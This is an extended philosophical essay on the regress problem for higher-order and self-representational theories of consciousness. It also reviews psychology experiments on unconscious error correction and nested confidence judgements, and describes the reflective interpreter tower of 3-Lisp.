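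Brentano's answer had gone out of favour partly because it seemed to make people infallible about their own minds, and Armstrong objected that nobody is infallible about what their mental states cause. Thomasson considers this objection a poor reason to prefer a separate higher-order state, since Brentano's answer does not require infallibility about causes.

### Reasons for giving up the separate state

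Kriegel thinks a separate state would make the driver's awareness too indirect. If B is distinct from A, then A normally helps to cause B, and a process that takes time comes between her seeing and her awareness of it. Rosenthal admits that nothing can come between them if the awareness is part of the seeing, but he answers that the awareness only has to *seem* direct, and that it will if she has not consciously inferred that she is seeing red.

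Kriegel replies that this condition excludes nothing. A conscious inference must start from a conscious state, and A is unconscious until B occurs, so no process leading from A to B could be a conscious inference. A patient may consciously infer from her therapist's remarks that she is angry with her mother, but her inference starts from the remarks, not the anger. Rosenthal can largely avoid this objection by excluding conscious inference from any source, including a therapist's remarks.

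Kriegel also mentions a harder case, from the philosopher Bernard Kobes. Suppose the driver's awareness of her seeing results from an unconscious inference, and training makes her aware of this inference. On Rosenthal's condition, her seeing would then stop being conscious. It is hard to believe that learning more about her own mind could have this effect.

Kriegel also objects that a separate state would leave consciousness without effects. If A is conscious only because B is about it, A is the same in itself whether or not it is conscious. Many philosophers think that what a state can cause depends only on what it is like in itself, so being conscious would make no difference to what A does. But B can have effects of its own. The attentive driver can say "I saw the light" because she has B, and the distracted driver cannot. A defender of Rosenthal could say that we mean this difference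 when we say that consciousness matters.

### Kriegel's argument from the regress

In 2003, Kriegel, in *Consciousness as Intransitive Self-Consciousness*, distinguished being self-conscious *of* a thought from thinking it self-consciously. The driver who introspects is self-conscious of her seeing, while the driver who simply watches the light sees it self-consciously. He thinks the second kind of self-consciousness is present in every conscious state, and the regress gives him an argument that it cannot come from a separate state:

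1. When a person is in a conscious state, she is aware of being in it.
2. This awareness is itself conscious.
3. If the awareness were always a separate state, each conscious state would require another conscious state, and so on without end.
4. Nobody is in infinitely many mental states.
5. So some conscious states include an awareness of themselves.

Kriegel wants to conclude that all conscious states, not just some, represent themselves. The regress alone does not establish this, as Silins pointed out about the older versions of the argument. Kriegel can add that directness is a feature of every conscious state, but then his conclusion depends in large part on the argument about directness.

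In *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, Gertler (2012) questions the first premise. She argues that Kriegel's case for it does not rule out a less radical view of how consciousness and awareness are related, and that his theory could keep its main benefits without the premise.

Rosenthal accepts the first premise and rejects the second. The main support for the second is how experience seems to the person who has it. Antonelli (2021), in *Consciousness and Intentionality in Franz Brentano*, says that consciousness seems immediate and beyond dispute, and that it is hard to see how an unconscious event could account for this. Kriegel compares awareness of one's own experience to peripheral vision. While the driver looks at the light, she also sees the dashboard without attending to it. Similarly, he thinks, she is faintly but consciously aware of her own seeing.

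Rosenthal can agree that it seems to her that she is seeing the light. On his theory, B makes it seem so without itself appearing to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gennaro, who also rejects the second premise, looked for Kriegel's faint awareness in his own experience and did not find it. He says that when he is absorbed in a concert or in building a bookcase, his consciousness is directed entirely outward. He adds that the edge of the visual field shows only that people can be inattentively conscious of things *outside* them.

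Introspection can't easily settle this. To find out whether she is conscious of her awareness while watching the traffic, the driver has to stop and examine her experience. On Rosenthal's theory, this gives her a third-order thought, which makes B conscious. She would therefore find that her awareness was conscious whether or not it had been a moment earlier. Memory might help, but she could easily confuse remembering that she saw the light with remembering that she was aware of seeing it. The second premise is therefore much less secure than the first, and without it there is no regress for a self-representing state to stop.

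### Three ways to do without a separate state

In the simplest version of Kriegel's theory, A and B are identical, so the driver's seeing is about both the light and itself. As with Brentano's single act, no state is left unmonitored at the top. But Kriegel sees a difficulty, because many philosophers hope to explain what a mental state is about by what normally causes it. A red light can cause the driver's seeing, but her seeing cannot cause itself, so this kind of explanation would not cover a state that is about itself.

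He therefore prefers a version in which the conscious state has two parts, A and B, and B is about A. One part can then help to cause the other. He compares this to a hard-boiled egg, which is hard because it has been boiled, even though being hard and having been boiled are both aspects of one egg. He admits that this version, without additions, may differ from Rosenthal's only in words, since it accepts the same two states and calls the pair the conscious state.

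To make the difference more than verbal, Kriegel requires a psychological process that binds A and B together, as chemical bonds turn atoms into a molecule. He illustrates this with Charles Siewert's imaginary blindsight patient, who can prompt herself to judge what is in her blind field and to make further judgements about those judgements. She might have an unconscious perception and a second-order judgement about it, and still not see consciously. Kriegel says that nothing has bound the two states together. He expects a bound pair to have effects that an unbound pair lacks, so experiments should be able to distinguish his theory from Rosenthal's.

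Kriegel also suggests that B might represent the whole state by representing one part of it, A, just as a painting can show a cabinet by showing only its front door. Since B is also part of the whole, it would then indirectly represent itself.

Even if this is right, it does not mean that B monitors itself. B could represent the whole state without containing any information about how B is working, just as a painting of a cabinet's door can represent the cabinet without showing whether it has a back. Monitoring requires such information, so in the two-part version B is still a top level that nothing monitors.

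Gennaro also holds that a conscious state is a complex of A and B, but he explicitly says that B is unconscious. He therefore stops the regress as Rosenthal does, with a state that is not itself monitored. Their theories differ mainly over cases in which A and B conflict or A is missing.

Kriegel calls the idea of an unconscious part of a conscious state "doubly implausible". First, whole states are conscious or unconscious, and it is unclear what it would mean for a part to be either. Second, if it does mean something, a part is presumably conscious because it belongs to a conscious state, so an unconscious part would be a contradiction. But Gennaro can define a conscious part as one the person is aware of. A conscious state can then have unconscious parts, just as a visible house can have invisible foundations.

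The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks that all these theories mistakenly treat a conscious experience as an *object*. *Heidelberg School* (2007), his discussion of a group of German philosophers that included Dieter Henrich, describes higher-order theories as holding that a state becomes conscious when another state takes it as its object. For Brentano and Kriegel, the state takes itself as its object. Zahavi follows Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, in holding that a person normally lives through her experiences and makes objects of them only when she reflects.

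Henrich's argument for a view of this kind is itself a regress argument. Suppose that a person becomes aware of herself by noticing something and recognising it as herself. To recognise it, she must already know something about herself that it matches. If she learned this by recognising something as herself, she must have known something about herself even earlier, and so on. For example, Perry's supermarket shopper might closely study the shopper with the torn bag in a mirror without realising that he was looking at himself.

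The argument shows that some self-awareness does not depend on recognising oneself, but it leaves open whether this self-awareness has an object. Even if the word "I" refers automatically to whoever uses it, it still refers to someone, and a self-representing state might refer to itself in a similar way.

On Zahavi's view there is no unmonitored monitor, because ordinary self-awareness does not track an experience the way one process tracks another. But then nothing checks the driver's seeing until she reflects on it, and her reflection is a further state that can be wrong. It is also hard to explain what living through an experience consists in. The Internet Encyclopedia notes that Zahavi recognises it is unsatisfying just to say that people are "acquainted" with their experiences.

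### Whether the regress returns inside the state

A state that represents itself needs no further state to represent it, but it may need endlessly many layers within itself. In *Brentanian Inner Consciousness and the Infinite Regress Problem* (2019), Marchesi distinguishes an *external* regress, a series of separate acts each directed at the one before, from an *internal* regress, which arises within a single act. He reads Brentano as holding that the awareness of hearing is a part of the act of hearing, fused with the rest of it, and argues that such an act inevitably has an internal regress.

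In *Representation and Regress*, Jordan makes a similar objection to the modern theories. She accepts that a self-representing state avoids a regress of acts, but argues that it leads to a regress of *contents*, the things that the state represents. She considers five ways of avoiding this second regress and rejects them all.

Such a regress could begin if the driver's state represented everything about what it represents. It would represent the light, so it would also have to represent that it represents the light, then represent that further fact, and so on. No finite description could spell all this out. A complete description of 100 words would have to include those 100 words and at least one more to say that the state represents them, which would make it longer than 100 words.

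But a thing can refer to itself without describing itself in full. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is true and about itself, but it does not contain a copy of itself. The phrase "this sentence" refers to the whole sentence, and the rest gives only its word count. It leaves out the number of letters, the language, and the fact that the sentence refers to itself. A mental state might likewise represent itself as a seeing of red and leave out everything else about itself, including the fact that it represents itself.

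Textor defends Brentano in much this way in *A Relation ‘that relates itself to itself’, Some Regress Threats*. The German philosopher Ulrich Pothast had argued that the regress returns because, for Brentano, the awareness of hearing a tone presents itself *as* a presentation of itself. Textor replies that Brentano does not hold this. *Brentano's Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the point in terms of parts and wholes. The listener is aware of her whole act of hearing, which includes that awareness. An internal regress would begin only if she also had to be aware of the awareness *in particular*.

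This stops the internal regress, but it makes Kriegel's second premise harder to defend. He needs the awareness itself to be conscious. If a person does not have to be aware of it in particular, it can only be conscious because it belongs to a whole that she is aware of. But belonging to such a whole is not enough. The driver's seeing probably includes steps that detect edges and correct for the colour of the daylight, and she is not aware of those. A defender of Kriegel has to explain why the awareness is conscious when these parts of her seeing are not. If he says that she is aware of it in particular, the internal regress threatens again.

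Antonelli would avoid the problem by denying that awareness, as Brentano understands it, is a representation. When Brentano says that someone has a "presentation" of cold, Antonelli argues, he means that she feels cold, not that something in her mind stands for the cold. Similarly, to be aware of hearing is just to live through the hearing, so there are no layers of content to multiply. But this reading brings Brentano close to Zahavi and leaves him with the same difficulty of explaining what such awareness is.

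Kenneth Williford, an American philosopher who defends self-representation, has argued that an infinite structure inside a conscious state need not be a problem. He models it with an unusual kind of set theory. A set is a collection of things, and in standard set theory no set can contain itself. Some alternative theories allow it, so there can be a set *S* that contains just the red light and *S*:

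*S* = {red light, *S*}

Replacing the *S* on the right with what it equals gives {red light, {red light, *S*}}, and we can repeat this forever. Yet a drawing of the set needs only two dots, one for *S* and one for the light, with an arrow from *S* to the light and another from *S* back to itself. The endless nesting comes from unfolding the loop, much as ⅓ becomes an endless row of threes when we write it as a decimal. If a self-representing state has this structure, a finite brain could be in that state.

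The model shows that complete self-containment is consistent, so the idea is not absurd in itself. It shows less about awareness, because the set *S* contains *S* but not the *fact* that it contains *S*. The layers are not a problem if self-representation only has to be a loop of this kind, but if the driver must be aware at every layer that her state represents itself, a loop is not obviously enough. It would also be surprising if her experience contained infinitely many layers that nobody has ever noticed. The internal regress is therefore a serious problem for a state that must represent everything about itself, but not for one that represents only some of its features.

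Self-reference would not protect either kind of state from error. "This sentence has six words" is false, even though it refers to itself just as successfully as the true sentence "This sentence has five words".

### The part that does the representing

Kidd (2011) writes that on every self-representational theory a conscious state has two parts, a representation of the world and a representation of the state itself. The driver's awareness, B, represents her seeing, A, so A is conscious. But B is now a part that does the representing, so we can ask what makes B conscious, which is the question the theory was supposed to avoid.

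Kriegel's answer is that B indirectly represents the whole, including B. In *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness*, Phillips examines the examples meant to make this answer natural, such as that a person who sees the front of an apple thereby sees the apple. The step from part to whole is less natural in other cases. A car's temperature gauge represents the temperature of the coolant but does not represent the engine, even though the coolant is closely integrated with it. If representing a part is not always enough to represent the whole, Kriegel has to explain why it is enough in the case of consciousness.

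Even where the step is natural, it may reflect what people know rather than what their perceptions represent. Someone who sees the front of an apple expects it to have a back because she knows about apples, and that expectation could explain why we say she sees the apple. There is no such knowledge in B's case, so the comparison gives little support to the claim that B represents itself.

Rosenthal has a separate argument that awareness of a state cannot be that same state. Suppose the driver consciously doubts whether the light will change soon. Her awareness of the doubt has to be an assertion that she *is* in doubt. If doubting and asserting are different attitudes, and a single state can have only one attitude, then the doubt and the awareness of it must be two states. A defender of self-representation could answer that one state can be a doubt about one thing and an assertion of another.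 The more natural answer is that the state has a doubting part and an asserting part, but this raises the question about the representing part again.

Brentano could deny that there are two parts in the relevant sense. Kriegel explains in his 2016 study of Brentano that Brentano distinguished parts that can exist separately from parts that we can distinguish only in thought. Marie Antoinette's head was a part of her in the first sense, since it could be cut off. Her smile was a part of her only in the second sense, because it could not exist apart from her face. In reality there was just her face, arranged in a certain way. Similarly, someone who sees and hears an aeroplane could go deaf and still see it, but her awareness of seeing it could not exist without the seeing.

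If awareness is like a smile, it is a mistake to ask what makes the representing part conscious, because there is no such part. There is only one state, which we can describe as seeing the light or as being aware of seeing it. Kriegel recognises that this raises the question of what, if anything, about the state makes both descriptions accurate. If nothing does, the theory is mysterious, but if something does, that thing seems a better candidate for what consciousness is.

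The distracted driver sees the light without being aware of seeing it, as a face can exist without a smile, so something must be different in the attentive driver. A smile depends on muscles, which are separate parts of the face and can fail on their own, as in some strokes. If awareness likewise depends on a brain process that isn't needed for seeing, that process can also fail on its own. Calling the seeing and the awareness of it a single state would not show that anything in the driver's brain monitors the process.

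## Experiments on unconscious monitoring and on confidence about confidence (2010–2026)

Experiments can partly answer whether one brain process monitors another without the person's awareness. Psychologists have mostly investigated this by studying mistakes. Someone who corrects a mistake must have detected it somehow, and an experimenter can then ask whether she noticed it.

### Errors that typists correct without noticing

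In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump tested skilled typists on a computer that corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes how the typists believed the screen, taking the blame for inserted errors and not reporting errors that the computer had corrected. Yet their typing slowed down only after errors they had really made. Logan and Crump explain this with an outer loop that deals with words and checks them on the screen, and an inner loop that controls the keystrokes and detects errors in them.

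The slowing shows that something in the typist distinguished real errors from false ones. That something may not have been a monitor, because whatever disturbed one keystroke could also have delayed the next. A typist might also have briefly felt the slip and then trusted the screen.

Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, looked for cases in which typists pressed the backspace key to change a letter and then denied having made an error. Such behaviour is harder to explain as a mere disturbance. In two online studies, typists heard words of seven or eight letters and had 1.8 seconds to type each one. They then said whether they had made an error, and the instructions stressed that a corrected error still counted.

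The typists made 14,841 errors. In the first study they used the backspace key on 900 of these trials, and on 173 of the 900 (19 per cent) they reported no error. In the second study they had to type out "yes" or "no", so that a single slip could not produce the wrong answer, and the figure fell to 10 per cent. The second study also asked typists who had used the backspace key but denied an error whether they had tried to correct anything, and in 61 per cent of these cases they said no.

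The typists may have noticed their corrections and forgotten them a second later. Pinet and Nozari reply that people remember the beginning and end of a list best, so if forgetting were the explanation, unreported corrections should cluster in the middle of words, and they did not. This argument is only moderately convincing, since memory for one's own keystrokes may not work like memory for a list. The timing is stronger evidence. After pressing backspace, typists took an average of 164 milliseconds to type the next letter when they later failed to report the correction, and 182 when they reported it. Pinet and Nozari suggest that an automatic process replaces the wrong letter with the next most active one, and that typists become aware of the repair only if it takes long enough to attract attention.

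The typists also made the opposite mistake. In the second study they claimed to have attempted a correction on 825 trials in which they never touched the backspace key, so some of their denials were probably careless answers. But carelessness does not obviously explain why the unreported repairs were faster. The simplest reading is that people sometimes detect and repair an error without being aware of doing so.

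### The brain's response to an error

For about a decade, the best-known evidence for unconscious error detection came from scalp electrodes. When someone presses the wrong button, the electrodes record a negative wave, called the *error negativity*, that begins at about the moment of the press and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that this wave was just as large after errors people failed to report as after errors they reported. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, count eleven studies that repeated this finding, but also six in which the wave was larger for reported errors.

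Shalgi and Deouell think the studies disagree because "unreported" is too loose a category. A cautious person may half suspect an error and still answer that she was right. If enough such trials are counted as unnoticed errors, their average will show a wave even if truly unnoticed errors produce none. To separate suspected errors from unnoticed ones, Shalgi and Deouell asked people after each response whether it had been correct, then had them bet money on that answer. When people had made an error but bet heavily that they were right, the wave was no larger than after a correct response. When they were unsure, the wave was of intermediate size whether or not they had made an error. Shalgi and Deouell conclude that there is "no clear-cut electrophysiological evidence for the unconscious processing of errors".

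Nozari replied to similar doubts in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020). She argues that the wave still occurs when people are unaware of an error, even if it is smaller, so something unconscious must produce it. This does not explain the betting study's finding that errors people confidently missed produced no extra wave. She argues more convincingly that the process behind the wave may trigger awareness of the error, which would explain why a larger wave goes with more awareness.

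If so, the betting method has a limitation. Heavy bets on having been right select trials on which the person did not suspect an error. If the monitor normally makes her suspicious, these will mostly be trials on which it also failed to detect the error. The missing wave would then show that the monitor had failed, but leave open whether she is aware of the monitor when it succeeds. Shalgi and Deouell suggest that the wave is necessary for awareness of the error, and that later signals, such as feedback from the moving hand, may also be needed.

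Most of these experiments test whether a person is aware of her error, but Rosenthal's reply to the regress is about whether she is aware of the state that makes her aware. Someone who presses the wrong button and thinks "oops" is aware of her error, but she need not be aware of whatever detected it. An unconscious monitor could therefore detect the errors people notice as well as those they miss.

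Lucie Charles and colleagues reported in 2013 that people can detect their errors without producing the error negativity wave. They masked a stimulus so that people couldn't see it, had them respond to it anyway, and then made them choose whether the response was "right" or "wrong". According to Shalgi and Deouell's account of the study, people recognised their errors more often than chance, although these errors produced no error negativity. Charles and colleagues explain this with two routes from the eye to a decision. A fast, unconscious route can set off the response, while a slower one produces a conscious intention, and the wave occurs when the two conflict. On this explanation, a person who never sees the stimulus forms no conscious intention for the response to conflict with, but weak evidence from the stimulus can still give her a hunch about whether she was right.

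Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, cite the study as strong evidence for "unconsciously deployed metacognitive judgments". The participants did not see the stimulus, but they chose "right" or "wrong" deliberately and knew they were choosing. The study is therefore good evidence that a conscious guess about one's own performance can draw on information one is not aware of, but weaker evidence that the judgement itself was unconscious.

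### Knowing when one is wrong without knowing the answer

In blindsight, people answer well but have little idea that they are doing so. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported the reverse. It pooled data from 450 students who had memorised strings of letters that followed undisclosed rules. The students then saw 60 or 64 new strings, half of which followed those rules. For each string, they said whether it obeyed the rules and how confident they were.

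Scott and colleagues wanted to study people who had learned nothing that helped them answer. They picked the 33 students who had scored no better than chance on the first three-quarters of the test and analysed only their answers to the last quarter, because selecting people by their overall scores would have included some who were merely unlucky. These students were right 50 per cent of the time when they expressed some confidence, which is chance level, but only 42 per cent of the time when they said they were guessing.

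The students' confidence therefore carried information that their answers lacked. If they had reversed every answer they called a guess, they would have got 58 per cent of those right. Scott and colleagues suggest that an implicit error monitor lowered the students' confidence after a wrong answer, using information that was not available when they chose it. The researchers rule out that students pressed the wrong key and noticed. Such slips would reduce accuracy on guesses below chance only if the students knew something about the rules, and then their confident answers would have been right about 58 per cent of the time.

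The finding is a problem for signal detection theory, a standard model in which a person bases both her answer and her confidence on the same internal signal. If that signal contains no information about whether a string obeys the rules, a strong signal is no more likely than a weak one to lead to the right answer, so her confidence cannot track her accuracy.

Although the study had 450 participants, its central result comes from 33 people, with 15 or 16 answers from each, and was only moderately significant (*p* = 0.028). Scott and colleagues first selected people using half of the test, but those people did better than chance on the other half, so the researchers used three-quarters of the test instead. They had a good reason for the change, but a result that depends on it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, it shows that a monitor can use information that the process it monitors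 did not use. It does not show that the students' confidence was unconscious, because they knew how confident they felt.

### Judging a judgement of confidence

Psychologists call an answer to a task a Type-1 judgement. A Type-2 judgement is a rating of confidence in that answer, and a Type-3 judgement is about how good the confidence rating was. A student makes a Type-3 judgement when she feels sure she failed an exam but doubts that feeling because she always has it.

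Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022) went one order further in *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*. Their 12 observers, three of whom were co-authors, each did 800 trials. On each trial, observers chose which of two striped patches had the wider stripes and rated their confidence in the choice as high or low. After every second trial, they also chose which of their last two confidence ratings better reflected their performance, then rated their confidence in that choice as high or low. This last rating was a fourth-order judgement.

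A low confidence rating can be more appropriate than a high one. If an observer had no idea which patch was right and gave low confidence, her rating was clearly appropriate. If she gave high confidence on another trial but nearly gave low, that rating is more doubtful. The observers seem to have understood this, since on average they preferred a low rating to a high one on 34 per cent of trials.

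Recht and colleagues compare the observers with an ideal observer who makes all four judgements from the strength of the visual evidence. Let *x* be the difference in evidence between the patches, positive if it favours the left. Suppose that *x* is 0.1 on trial A and −1.2 on trial B, and that the observer gives high confidence when *x* is above 1 or below −1.

1. She answers "left" on A and "right" on B, according to the sign of *x*.
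2. She gives low confidence on A, because 0.1 is less than 1, and high confidence on B, because 1.2 is more than 1.
3. The evidence on A is 0.9 away from her limit of 1, and the evidence on B is only 0.2 away. She therefore trusts her rating on A more.
4. These two distances differ by 0.7. If she requires a difference of at least 0.5 to be confident, she gives high confidence in her choice of A.

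The real observers did better than chance at every order. Their high-confidence answers were right more often than their low-confidence ones. This gap in accuracy was wider on the trials they chose as having the better rating, and their fourth-order confidence helped predict how much wider.

Most observers fell further behind the ideal at higher orders, but some did better at the third or fourth order than at the one below. This would be impossible if each judgement only added noise to the evidence used by the next. Recht and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of noise. *Perception-like* noise damages the evidence, so it affects every later judgement. *Decision-like* noise leaves the evidence intact and affects only the current response, for example because the observer's threshold for "high" confidence drifts.

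This experiment gives only weak support for two kinds of noise. In the most cautious comparison, the model with both had a 0.38 probability of being the best, against 0.33 and 0.29 for its two rivals. A later experiment gives better evidence that at least some of the noise does not depend on the order of the judgement. Ten of the observers returned, and this time they chose between trials at the second order and rated their confidence at the third. The amount of noise depended on the task, and choosing was about as noisy at the second order as it had been at the third.

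Nested judgement has a limit even for the ideal observer, who adds no noise. Everything she can learn comes from the original evidence, and each further judgement distinguishes good performance from bad less well than the last. Recht and colleagues calculate that it could take up to 8,000 trials to tell an ideal fifth-order judge from someone guessing as precisely as they could at the third order. They think judgements beyond the fourth order are unlikely to be useful in practice.

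### Whether a third-order judgement is anything new

Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, asked whether Type-3 judgements need a separate system. The 36 people in their analysis saw two squares for 300 milliseconds and judged which contained more dots. In one condition they reported low or high confidence, then low or high certainty that this confidence was appropriate. In the other they gave a single confidence rating from 1 to 4.

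The researchers measured how informative the confidence ratings were. They started with *d*′, a measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of display apart:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If a person says "left" on 84 per cent of the trials where left is correct and on 16 per cent of the others, her *d*′ is *z*(0.84) − *z*(0.16), or about 1 − (−1) = 2. *Meta-d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce her pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ gives *metacognitive efficiency*, which is 1 if she makes full use of the evidence behind her answers when rating her confidence, and 0.5 if her ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with half her *d*′.

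Efficiency was 0.96 when people were certain that their confidence was appropriate and 0.46 when they were not, so the Type-3 ratings were informative. Zheng and colleagues also found no sign that these ratings added noise, which one might expect if a separate system had to read the output of the first. They infer that one system, used repeatedly, makes both kinds of judgement.

The other condition complicates the inference, because the gap in efficiency appeared there too, although participants made no Type-3 judgements. Zheng and colleagues treated a rating of 1 or 4 as a confidence judgement made with certainty, and a rating of 2 or 3 as one made without it. Efficiency was 0.98 for the "certain" ratings and 0.45 for the others, almost exactly as before.

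Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, point out that the Type-3 question in that study may only have invited a finer Type-2 rating, because it asked people who had given high confidence whether they were absolutely confident or just had a strong feeling. Zheng and colleagues reply that the results were the same for people who had not yet seen the four-point scale. But those people could still have taken the second question as asking for a more precise answer to the first.

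In Sherman and Seth's own experiment, each trial was an "exam" in which people judged which side of the screen had more dots and then predicted their grade from A to D. After each pair of exams, they selected the one whose predicted grade better matched the true result. Among the 30 people analysed, confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better on the selected trials, by 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but metacognitive efficiency did not differ between the selected trials and the others.

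Sherman and Seth suspected that people were using a shortcut. They could do fairly well by selecting whichever exam had the more extreme grade, A or D, without assessing their confidence any further. When the researchers kept only pairs in which both grades were B or C, the advantage of the selected trials fell to zero. When they compared pairs in which both grades were the same, the advantage was no longer significant. This second result is much weaker evidence than the first, because the advantage hardly shrank, from 0.04 to 0.03. In Recht and colleagues' data, which came from only 12 people, it went from 0.05 to 0.04.

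Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier version of Sherman and Seth's study as a replication of Recht and colleagues' study. Sherman and Seth confirm that people can often select the trial on which their confidence was more accurate. But they also offer a simpler explanation of how people do this, so their study is not independent support for a third level of monitoring.

Choosing the extreme grade, as the simpler explanation proposes, is a rough version of the calculation that Recht and colleagues' ideal observer makes. She trusts the rating whose evidence was further from her limit for high confidence, and with four grades those ratings will mostly be As and Ds. Both studies are therefore compatible with the view that people make Type-3 judgements by reusing the information behind their Type-2 judgements.

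### Orders of judgement and layers of machinery

The ideal observer makes judgements of four orders from two numbers, 0.1 and −1.2. At each order after the first, she only has to measure how far something is from a limit, or compare two such distances, so one mechanism could do this several times. Recht and colleagues make the same point about the brain, arguing that it would be unrealistic to suppose that there is one brain area for third-order judgements and a still higher one for the fourth, beyond the higher areas that researchers have proposed for second-order judgements.

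Even second-order judgements may not need a separate monitor. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, review models in which a person decides by adding up evidence over time. The running total *v* changes at each step by a steady amount *δ*, which depends on the quality of the evidence, plus some random noise:

*v*(next) = *v*(now) + *δ* + noise

She responds as soon as the total reaches a limit, say +10 for "left" or −10 for "right". Suppose that "left" is correct, but early noise takes the total to −10 and she presses "right". Evidence still passing through her visual system keeps adding to the total. If the total climbs back above zero, it supports "left", and she can recognise the error. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt compared this to a committee that decides before all the votes are in. The late votes reveal the mistake without anyone having to audit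 the committee.

Something still has to compare the new total with the response, but this comparison can be simple and does not require a second system that evaluates the evidence separately. Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen recorded from neurons in monkeys that could either make a difficult visual choice or take a smaller but certain reward. The neurons that kept the running total had intermediate activity when the monkeys took the certain reward. Kiani and Shadlen concluded that no separate monitor was needed to explain the monkeys' confidence. The main evidence here for a second system comes from Scott and colleagues' students, whose confidence seems to have reflected information that their answers did not.

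Even when a person uses one mechanism repeatedly, there is still an unmonitored top level. That level is the latest use of the mechanism, so it changes each time the person uses the mechanism again.

Reusing the mechanism also limits what the higher judgements can detect. Suppose noise in the visual system makes *x* 1.8 when it should have been −0.3. The observer gives the wrong answer with high confidence. She will probably trust that rating too, because 1.8 is well above her limit of 1, and further judgements from the same number cannot reveal the error. Shalgi and Deouell make a related distinction between a slip, in which a person had the information she needed but acted too soon, and a mistake, in which the information was missing. She can detect a slip by using the information a moment later, but after a mistake the information will usually still be missing when she checks.

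### Unawareness of paralysis

Some people with a paralysed limb do not know that it is paralysed. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition *anosognosia* in 1914. It most often follows a stroke in the right half of the brain that paralyses the left side of the body. When asked to raise her left arm, a patient may say she has done so even though it is still lying on the bed. Loss of feeling in the arm is not enough to explain this, because other patients with numb, paralysed limbs know that they cannot move them.

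One explanation is that the brain normally compares the movement it expects with signals from the limb, and that a person notices her arm has failed to move because the two don't match. If a stroke damages this comparison, the brain detects no mismatch. It also detects none if she no longer forms an intention to move the arm, because it then expects no movement. In either case, she gets no warning that the arm has failed or that the monitoring process has failed, so the arm seems to her to work.

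Researchers still disagree about what causes anosognosia, and there may be no single explanation that covers every patient. But the condition shows that a person can lose an important check on herself without noticing. Her doctor can see that her arm has not moved, because the doctor does not rely on the damaged process.

### Monitoring a state without making it conscious

These experiments support part of what Rosenthal's theory requires. If typists can detect and repair errors without being aware of it, then a state that tracks another state need not itself be conscious. This does not show that such a state can make the state it tracks conscious, and some of the results suggest that monitoring often does not. In Charles and colleagues' study, people recognised some of their errors without seeing the stimulus. In Pinet and Nozari's, a monitoring process detected the wrong letter, but the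 typist remained unaware of the error.

Rosenthal can accept these results, because he separates higher-order awareness from metacognition. A process that finds a mismatch between two keystrokes and triggers the backspace key need not involve any thought that one is seeing a letter. The typing results are therefore evidence neither against his theory nor for it. A higher-order theorist who held that *any* monitoring makes a state conscious would find them much harder to explain.

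The experiments on nested confidence bear even less on the question. The observers saw the patches and dots consciously and gave every rating deliberately. The experimenters varied how many judgements people made and measured how accurate those judgements were. They did not compare conscious with unconscious seeing, so a theorist who thinks that seeing is conscious without any higher-order state could accept all the results.

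A more direct test would interfere only with a person's higher-order thought and leave her visual processing intact. If she then stopped seeing the stimulus consciously, that would be some evidence for Rosenthal. But the experimenter would have to rely on what she said, and a person needs some awareness of her own seeing to report it. An opponent could say that she still saw the stimulus consciously and had only lost the ability to report it.

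## Machines built with several monitoring levels (1982–2025)

Since the early 1980s, engineers have designed several kinds of machine that monitor themselves, and many of these engineers had to find an answer to the regress. A machine's designer decides which parts monitor which others, while experimenters studying the human brain have to infer this from behaviour. The designer can therefore say which part of the machine, if any, is unmonitored.

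### A tower of interpreters

A computer often runs a program through another program, an *interpreter*, which reads the first program's instructions and carries them out one at a time. The interpreter keeps records that the program usually cannot use, such as what each name in the program currently stands for and what remains to be done after the current step. A program that could read these records could examine its own running. But the interpreter is also a program, and whatever runs it keeps records too, so the question of whether a program can read the records of its own running arises again one level up.

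Smith answered the regress with a programming language called 3-Lisp, which he presented in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), he explained the aim using the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what she did wrong. She needs a specific description of what she was doing when she capsized, a vantage point from which to think about it, and a way for her conclusions to change how she paddles. Smith wanted to give a running program all three.

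The interpreter for 3-Lisp is itself written in 3-Lisp. The user's program runs at level 0, and an interpreter at level 1 runs it. A second copy of the interpreter at level 2 runs the first copy, a third runs the second, and so on without end. A program may contain special procedures that run one level up, as part of its own interpreter. One of Smith's examples checks whether a name currently stands for anything. The program at level 0 cannot access this information, but the procedure can look it up in a table at level 1.

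*The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, by Smith's colleague Jim des Rivières (1984), explains why 3-Lisp doesn't require a computer to run infinitely many programs at once, which would be impossible. At almost every level, the interpreter only runs another copy of itself in the usual way, and des Rivières calls such a level "boring". He defines a program's *degree of introspection*, D, as the smallest number such that all levels above it are boring. An ordinary program has D = 1. A program that runs one of its own procedures at level 1 has D = 2, and one that also does so at level 2 has D = 3.

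The computer needs only one real interpreter, which des Rivières calls G and which programmers can write by standard methods. G can run any program with D = 1 directly. A program with D = 3 needs only two copies of the 3-Lisp interpreter between it and G. Since D is usually unknown in advance, G starts by running the program directly. If the program calls a procedure that belongs one level up, G computes the state that level's interpreter would have been in had it been running all along, creates that state, and continues from there. G removes the level when it is no longer needed. Smith reports that the whole implementation takes about 50 lines of code.

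Rosenthal's account of introspection is similar, because the driver has a third-order thought only when she examines her experience. In both cases another level is always possible, but only a few ever exist.

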